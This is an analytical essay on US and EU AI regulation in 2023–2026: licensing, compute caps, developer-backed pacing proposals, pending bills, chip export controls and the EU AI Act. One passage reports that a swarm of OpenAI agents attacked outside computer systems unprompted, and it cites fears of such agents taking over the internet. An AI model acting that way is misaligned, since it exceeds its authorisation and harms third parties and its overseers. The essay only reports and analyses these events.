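Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for licensing instead. On May 16, 2023, he proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government create an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep the license, a company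 would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

The senators also cited national security, and the framework that proposed licensing also called for export controls to keep advanced chips and models from China and Russia. Five weeks later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, but Congress never passed the new statute that licensing needed. Licensing therefore met one of the two conditions for security fit. It served a security goal, but no agency had the power to carry it out.

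Only some developers supported licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also proposed licenses for highly capable models in May 2023. IBM opposed a licensing regime, and Google wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own fields. OpenAI later changed its position, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. Congress never voted on licensing while OpenAI supported it, so nobody knows whether that support would have made a difference.

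Compute caps have had much less support from companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Monitors would watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and countries would move large groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could visit. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

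That cap is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. It would permit the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above but not GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Every frontier developer would have to stop training models of the size it sells. The plan also needs an agreement with China, the country that most American security policy on AI aims to stay ahead of. The proposal has almost no security fit or industry acceptance, and only the most worried camp asked for it, so either those shortcomings or the lack of agreement among rival camps can explain its failure.

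### The developers ask for limits

Two events in summer 2026 changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

Amodei's essay of September 12 proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of everyone else. Amodei described the plan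 as pacing rather than a pause, because training would continue.

Altman agreed within hours, while Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, backed the direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On September 29, the day these companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a binding bill. Under its terms, as reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would write enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

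Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it. The objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he brought up the race with China. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

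The developers tried again on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), whose proposals are closer to a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. That is close to licensing, but a developer could go ahead unless officials objected, whereas a license would require the developer to get permission first. Amodei still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

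On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo that went further in one respect, arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The limits would cap capability rather than computing power, and someone would have to decide whether the proof was good enough. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

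Two days later, no federal law had followed. In early December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills still in committee and lawmakers already planning for the new Congress in January.

### What the pending bills would require

Most of the bills before Congress are much milder than licensing. The most developed began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on June 4, 2026. They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table lists these and the main alternatives as of early December.

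| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act** (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks; penalties up to $1 million a day; three-year block on state laws about AI development | Discussion draft |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Obernolte, Trahan) | Large developers publish and follow safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year; licensed organizations assess the very largest | Introduced; no floor vote |
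| **S. 2938** (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department tests advanced AI and evaluates risks such as loss of control | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| **S. 5061** (Warner, July) | National Security Agency gets access 21 days before release; at least $100,000 a day for refusing it | Introduced; no floor vote |
| **Warner's September bill** | Enforceable standards; government access 45 days before release | Blocked September 29 |
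| **Kill-switch bill** (Lieu, Moran) | Powerful models need a shutdown mechanism; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Introduced; no floor vote |
| **Superintelligence ban** (Sanders, Casar) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI; up to 20 years in prison | No floor vote |

The June draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act provides for licensing the organizations that check the largest developers, but not the developers or their models. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers if they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate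 plan. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

Hawley's position has also softened since 2023. His current bill with Blumenthal would set up a testing program at the Energy Department instead of a licensing body. He told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". The bill would still bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in the program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

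Warner's July bill is harder to classify. It would require providers to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, but they wouldn't need approval to release the model or have to fix what the testers found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls it "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The law firm also notes that the bill doesn't say what happens if the agency hasn't finished testing after 21 days.

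Other senators hadn't yet published the text of their proposals. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working with Cruz on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted federal standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, and independent audits. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that she wasn't part of the Thune–Klobuchar talks.

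### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab whose product is a single family of models. A business that builds many small custom models would have to pay those costs repeatedly, with much less revenue to cover them. This is a modern version of Stigler's entry barrier, and the argument doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because a rule can protect large companies even if they asked for it out of fear.

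One answer is to exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. It requires developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor only if, over 36 months, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending count as "very large". If the staff, the framework and the audits cost $20 million a year, the total over 36 months would be $60 million. That would be 0.6 percent of AI spending for a developer that spent $10 billion and 6 percent for one that spent $1 billion. For an exempt start-up that spent $30 million in total, it would have been twice the entire budget.

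The spending threshold excludes most of Sacks's "long tail". A business that customizes someone else's large model might technically have a frontier model, because the bill counts the computing power used to make the original, but its spending would be far below the threshold. Sacks's argument is stronger for a well-funded newcomer that has just spent its first billion dollars and has little revenue. At the lower threshold, the assumed $60 million would be more than the company had earned in three years.

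The objection applies more strongly to Warner's July bill. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, regardless of what its developer spends, so a small company with a dangerous model would have to register it and give the government access. AI safety advocates would say that small companies should be covered, since people can download small models, customize them and strip out their safeguards. But that argument conflicts with the exemption for small developers, which would leave out some dangerous models. Removing the exemption would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

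The fixed-cost argument also doesn't fit every part of Amodei's plan. An audit costs roughly the same for any developer, but a 60- to 90-day wait most sets back a developer that is using its own models to pull ahead. A rival below the threshold could use that time to catch up. But if every serious competitor had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead, so the effect of the wait depends heavily on which developers it covers.

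President Trump made nearly the opposite objection. In a September 14 post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Opponents of regulation thus disagreed about whether the rules would ruin the leading developers or protect them from competition.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. On this view, a company with an interest in a rule should be kept out of drafting it, but that interest doesn't justify having no rule.

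### Why no law followed

The autumn of 2026 is the hardest case for industry acceptance as a predictor. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted limits, recent hacking incidents gave Congress a security reason to act, and 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek. Anyone judging only by the leading developers' statements would have expected at least a modest law.

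A defender of the interest-based account can reply that industry acceptance is necessary for a new law but not sufficient. This fits the federal record, but it means acceptance can predict only which bills will fail, not which will pass. Nor is acceptance necessary for every binding measure, since the Commerce Department restricted chip exports over Nvidia's protests and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The claim would have to be limited to new laws that bind American developers, and a federal law that passed over their opposition would refute it.

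Most companies' positions on Warner's bill are unknown, so industry acceptance of it should not be scored as high. Musk and Hassabis backed the direction of an essay, which is much weaker evidence than support for a bill. Amodei's September essay contained no bill text, and Warner's bill called for 45 days of government access, longer than the 30 days that companies had reluctantly accepted in the voluntary program. In July, leading developers had proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. That suggests at least some of them wanted binding standards but preferred not to have a Commerce Department board write them.

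Three or four developers aren't the whole industry either. Meta and Nvidia, which had lobbied against early restrictions on open models, weren't among the companies that renewed the call on November 30. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that venture capitalists allied with Trump saw the safety warnings as a ploy by the dominant companies to lock in favorable rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is a little too strong, given OpenAI's memo of the same day and the statement by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that there was no way forward without regulation. Still, division within the industry explains the outcome better than the idea that Congress ignored a united one. As with the executive order in May, the opponents had better access to the president.

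The requests may have been strategic. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, describes industry leaders bracing for a Democratic Congress even as the White House welcomed them. A company that expects strict rules next year has a reason to ask for moderate ones now. Sacks argued that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down. Anthropic answered, in a passage quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. That answer is reasonable, because a rule for everyone can be worth having even when acting alone isn't. But competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that members of Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs asked for. House leaders instead scheduled a vote that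 week on a bill about who pays for data centers' electrical equipment.

Anthropic also took some burdensome steps that no law required. It began working with embedded evaluators, delayed some releases and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These steps don't rule out a commercial motive, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole campaign as talk. Support offered for strategic reasons is still support, so insincerity would explain the lack of a law only if the same companies had quietly worked against the bills. Lobbying disclosures would rarely reveal that.

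The president's opposition is a simpler explanation. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill Trump opposed.

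However, the president's own opposition seems to have mattered, and the three factors don't capture it. An advocate of the interest-based account could count it as part of security fit, because Trump and Johnson both cited the race with China. But Hawley used the hacking incidents as a security argument for regulation, so security concerns were raised on both sides.

Congress never sent Trump a bill, so his veto power can't fully explain why these proposals failed. Before Amodei's first essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election.

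The dispute over state laws is a large part of the problem. Cruz and several large developers wanted one federal standard in place of state laws. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The safety groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the June draft's three-year block on state laws, although the Alliance praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk. The clause most likely to win over the wider industry therefore reduced support for the bill among people who wanted stricter rules. A tally of who accepts a measure does not show this conflict, because it treats each group's support as independent of the others'.

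Finally, eleven weeks is a short time for Congress to act. The House left in mid-September for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, and some Democrats asked Johnson to delay it until lawmakers had passed safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported. California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. But senators had been discussing licensing since 2023, and Congress has sometimes moved quickly after a crisis.

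The pending bills expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members who want heavy regulation to face a president who wants a light touch, and hopes the result will be a light law. Basu thought in September that federal consensus was unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won. If Congress sends Trump a bill that the leading developers endorse and he vetoes it, his opposition will explain the outcome better than industry acceptance does. If he signs such a bill in 2027, the simplest explanation for why none became law in 2026 will be that Congress ran out of time.

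## Reversals: what changed before a policy was withdrawn or weakened

A government withdraws a measure on a particular day, so it is possible to check what changed in the weeks before. Failed bills are harder to study this way because a bill can die when nobody schedules a vote, often leaving no clear date or cause.

If interests drive policy, company or trade interests should shift before a reversal, while expert opinion may not change. For example, a company might find that a rule costs more than it expected, or a trading partner might threaten to withhold something the country needs. If ideas matter more, experts or the camps they belong to should change their minds first.

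Opposition from companies isn't enough to explain a reversal, because it may have been constant. Nvidia objected to chip controls for most of the period, both before the government tightened them and before it loosened them. Elections also make the cause of a reversal hard to identify, because a new president brings new ideas, advisers and donors to Washington at the same time.

### Biden's order, January 2025

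Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some control over industry. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Trump promised at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel the order. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, and Trump revoked the order on the day he took office.

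Part of the industry moved toward Trump after he promised in Iowa to repeal the order. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him in July 2024, seven months after the promise, and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. Their endorsement therefore can't have caused the promise. The largest developers hadn't campaigned publicly for repeal, and parts of the order repeated commitments they had made to the White House in 2023.

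The change of party explains this reversal better than the duties and costs the order placed on companies. If Kamala Harris had won the election, she would almost certainly have kept an order from her own administration, even though those duties and costs would have been the same. Trump had not campaigned against the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and they continued after he revoked the order, at the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI.

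### The Diffusion Rule, May 2025

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before he left office, over Nvidia's protests. Oracle also attacked it, and in February 2025 Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. In April, Anthropic instead asked the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The agency said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

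Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and during his visit Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Later that week the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and a preliminary agreement reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have capped a typical country in the Emirates' group at roughly 50,000 chips over about three years, although approved data center operators could have exceeded that.

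The timing fits the interest-based account well, since large sales that the rule would have obstructed became possible just before BIS dropped it. But the election was also necessary for the reversal, because Biden's officials had heard the same complaints from Nvidia and issued the rule anyway, while Trump wanted the Gulf deals.

### H20 chips, April to August 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the US export limits of October 2023. On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict sales of the chip there after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The government told Nvidia the same day that it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China, so Huang's access to the president did not prevent the restriction.

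Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use because of the restriction, and estimated that it would lose about $10.5 billion of sales over two quarters. The administration reversed its policy three months after halting the exports (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China.

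The timing fits both lobbying by Nvidia and a trade deal with China. Huang met Trump a few days before Nvidia announced on July 14 that it expected to get its licenses. Lutnick said the sales were part of an agreement under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. If Lutnick was right, the government traded a security restriction for supplies. But Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, which would be odd if Beijing had bargained hard for it. Lutnick may have presented a decision Nvidia had already won as part of the trade deal because that sounded better.

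Expert opinion hadn't moved in Nvidia's favor. On July 28, 20 security specialists and former officials asked Lutnick to restore the restriction, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

### The affiliates rule, September to November 2025

The suspension of the affiliates rule has a much clearer cause. The rule, which BIS issued on September 29, 2025, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. Until then, a Chinese company on the list could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary.

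Ten days later, China, which refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, announced sweeping controls on them. The controls covered foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, of which the United States had imported about $439 billion in 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed on a truce. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10.

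The rule had been in force for six weeks when officials gave it up. Its security fit was nearly perfect, because it closed an obvious loophole in existing controls and BIS already had the power to issue it. Officials gave it up because China had found a way to retaliate that would hurt the United States more than losing the rule would. This explanation does not depend on officials having stopped believing in the rule or a chipmaker having talked them out of it.

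The suspension fits the interest-based account if cost is defined broadly enough to include harm to trade. But a forecaster who scored the rule on September 28 would have had to guess how China would retaliate, and most lists of a rule's costs leave out possible responses by foreign governments.

### H200 chips, December 2025 to May 2026

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. A BIS rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, moved the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Exporters had to pay a 25 percent tariff, have the chips tested by a third party, and check their customers. The rule also capped how many chips they could sell.

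By May 11, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. An approval doesn't mean a sale took place, and Nvidia called its shipments limited.

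Neither the approvals nor the report gave a dollar value, but at an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the approved sales would be worth about $22 billion and the full request $85 billion. The tariff on the approved sales would bring the US government $5.5 billion. Lobbying cost far less. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) names the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the leader of the effort. Its sources said he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

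Nvidia won a related fight in Congress at about the same time. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the annual defense bill to include the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. Nvidia campaigned against it with White House support, and the final bill left it out.

The H200 decision is the best American example for the interest-based account. Nvidia had a great deal to gain, lobbied hard, and had constant access to the officials who decided. The truce probably helped, because the administration wanted calm relations with Beijing. But China doesn't seem to have asked for the chips, and it discouraged companies from buying them, as it had with the H20.

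Nvidia's Huang also argued on security grounds that a ban would surrender the market to Chinese chipmakers, whose products he said could now do much of what Nvidia's do, and he called worries about military use overblown. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) quotes a New York Times account of these views. If Trump accepted that argument on its merits, ideas played some part in the reversal, though they were one company's ideas and many security specialists in both parties rejected them.

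### Chip controls return through the defense bill

Congress then started to take the decision away from the Commerce Department. It has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. On July 14, 2026, news broke that the Senate's version for fiscal 2027 would include three bills on chips.

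| Bill | What it would do | Industry's position or gains |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Overwatch Act** | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restricts remote access | Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove it |
| **Chip Security Act** | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | The chip industry's trade group opposed it |
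| **MATCH Act** | Restricts sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment by companies such as the Dutch firm ASML | Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing with a permission requirement |

Trump had already barred sales to China of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. Senator Jim Banks sponsored the AI Overwatch Act and presented it as support for the president. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the act as codifying Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips. But a president can trade away a restriction that rests only on his own policy, and for 18 months he couldn't easily trade away the one in the act.

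The bills had support in both parties well before people outside Nvidia were discussing Huang's private life. Banks worked on them with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation also praised them. Its summary, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco), is mostly about competition with China and smuggling.

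Beijing immediately objected to the US chip curbs. A Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" and told the United States to stop politicizing trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defense bill on July 22, while the Senate was stalled on its version.

Nvidia and AMD stepped up their lobbying in September. Mills, citing Politico, reports that they pressed the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the provisions removed or softened. The timing favored them because Xi was visiting Washington, and Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference that Senate Democrats held during the visit to press Trump on his dealings with Xi. Warren asked Trump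 to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

OpenAI, one of the bills' likely supporters, also stopped pushing for the controls, according to congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). OpenAI buys huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, so it had a reason to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, but no one has shown that this was why it stopped.

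By the end of October, big American AI chipmakers and the Chinese government opposed the bills, and the White House had sided with Nvidia the year before. The Senate text still included them. Industry acceptance and trade costs would both have predicted that Congress would drop the bills, as it had dropped the GAIN AI Act, and only security fit would have predicted that it would keep them.

### The Nvidia scandal

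In November 2026 news reports revealed that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips and the former executive of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Huang resigned as chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

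Lawmakers and advocates immediately said the news made chip legislation more likely (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Reuters also reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push out Lutnick, whom lawmakers blamed for not adding dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List.

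The administration responded to the scandal by tightening one rule itself and arguing that this was enough. The following week, the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on instructions from the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule was a first step toward stopping Chinese companies from renting clusters of advanced chips in other countries. At about the same time, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it still had approvals. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no further limits on older chips were needed.

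Congress disagreed, and by November 24 Talking Points Memo was describing a possible veto-proof majority for tighter controls. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that Warren and several Republicans would pursue Nvidia even if Trump pressed the party to drop the matter.

The industry's technical objections also weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a Newsroom America article that draws on MIT Technology Review, reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking.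 Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. But on November 30 the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its software for tracking chips. If Foster is right, scoring the bill's cost from the trade group's public letter would have overstated it.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that American companies should get the most advanced chips, and Banks took this as support for the GAIN AI Act. Banks said that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight the bill and that Huang was now for it. Huang answered that he didn't recall calling the bill harmful and didn't know its details. His testimony is weak evidence for reports that he had come to favor stricter controls. He had also just lost and regained his job over a suspected spy, so he was unlikely to tell senators that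 they worry too much about China.

Nvidia had less to lose by then. Mills cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to around 8 percent by the end of 2026. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter that ended in October. The main clause of the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips that Nvidia was already barred from selling to China. ASML had more at stake because it expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and it got a concession on servicing.

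Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to include the three bills in the final defense package. He was reportedly the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, a claim that appears to come from Bloomberg, which relied on people familiar with the talks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, and Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) carries a longer version. Politico independently reported that Scott had signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the excerpt doesn't include the claim that his consent was the last needed.

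Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 4, so none of the three measures counts as adopted. Trump had repeatedly said he wanted to keep Blackwell chips from China, but that didn't amount to backing the bills. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the package because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants the bills to pass, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

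The scandal explains why Nvidia, which had beaten a similar measure a year earlier, was in a much worse position to beat these bills, but not why they were in the Senate text in July. A lobbying campaign that depends on one man's friendship with the president weakens when that man becomes an embarrassment. The interest-based account can describe this as a fall in the industry's power, but none of its three factors would have predicted it.

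### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union adopted its AI Act despite opposition from companies and several of its largest members. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by how people used it, so strict rules would apply to a system for screening job applicants but not to a spam filter. The proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do either job. France proposed covering these models in 2022, when it chaired the negotiations among member governments.

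By late 2023 France had changed its position and, in a joint paper with Germany and Italy, argued for self-regulation of these models so that European companies could compete. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects this change with Mistral, a French developer that had raised 105 million euros in June 2023. Cédric O, one of Mistral's co-founders, had been France's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that the Act could "kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. The interest-based account predicts this order of events, in which a national company appears and the government then changes its position to protect it.

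But the three governments lost most of the argument. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the three could not block the law on their own because EU voting rules require at least four member states to do so. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

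The duties served no existing security goal, since the Act leaves national security to the member states, so they are among the harder cases for the strong interest-based account to explain. A defender of that account can point out that the compromise was cheaper than what Parliament had asked for, and that it exempted open models below the top tier from much of the paperwork. Most leading developers, though not Meta, also signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. But they signed a year after the Act took effect, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would have accepted beforehand.

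The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due a year later. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus.

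The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began on August 2 as planned. The amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which started to apply in December.

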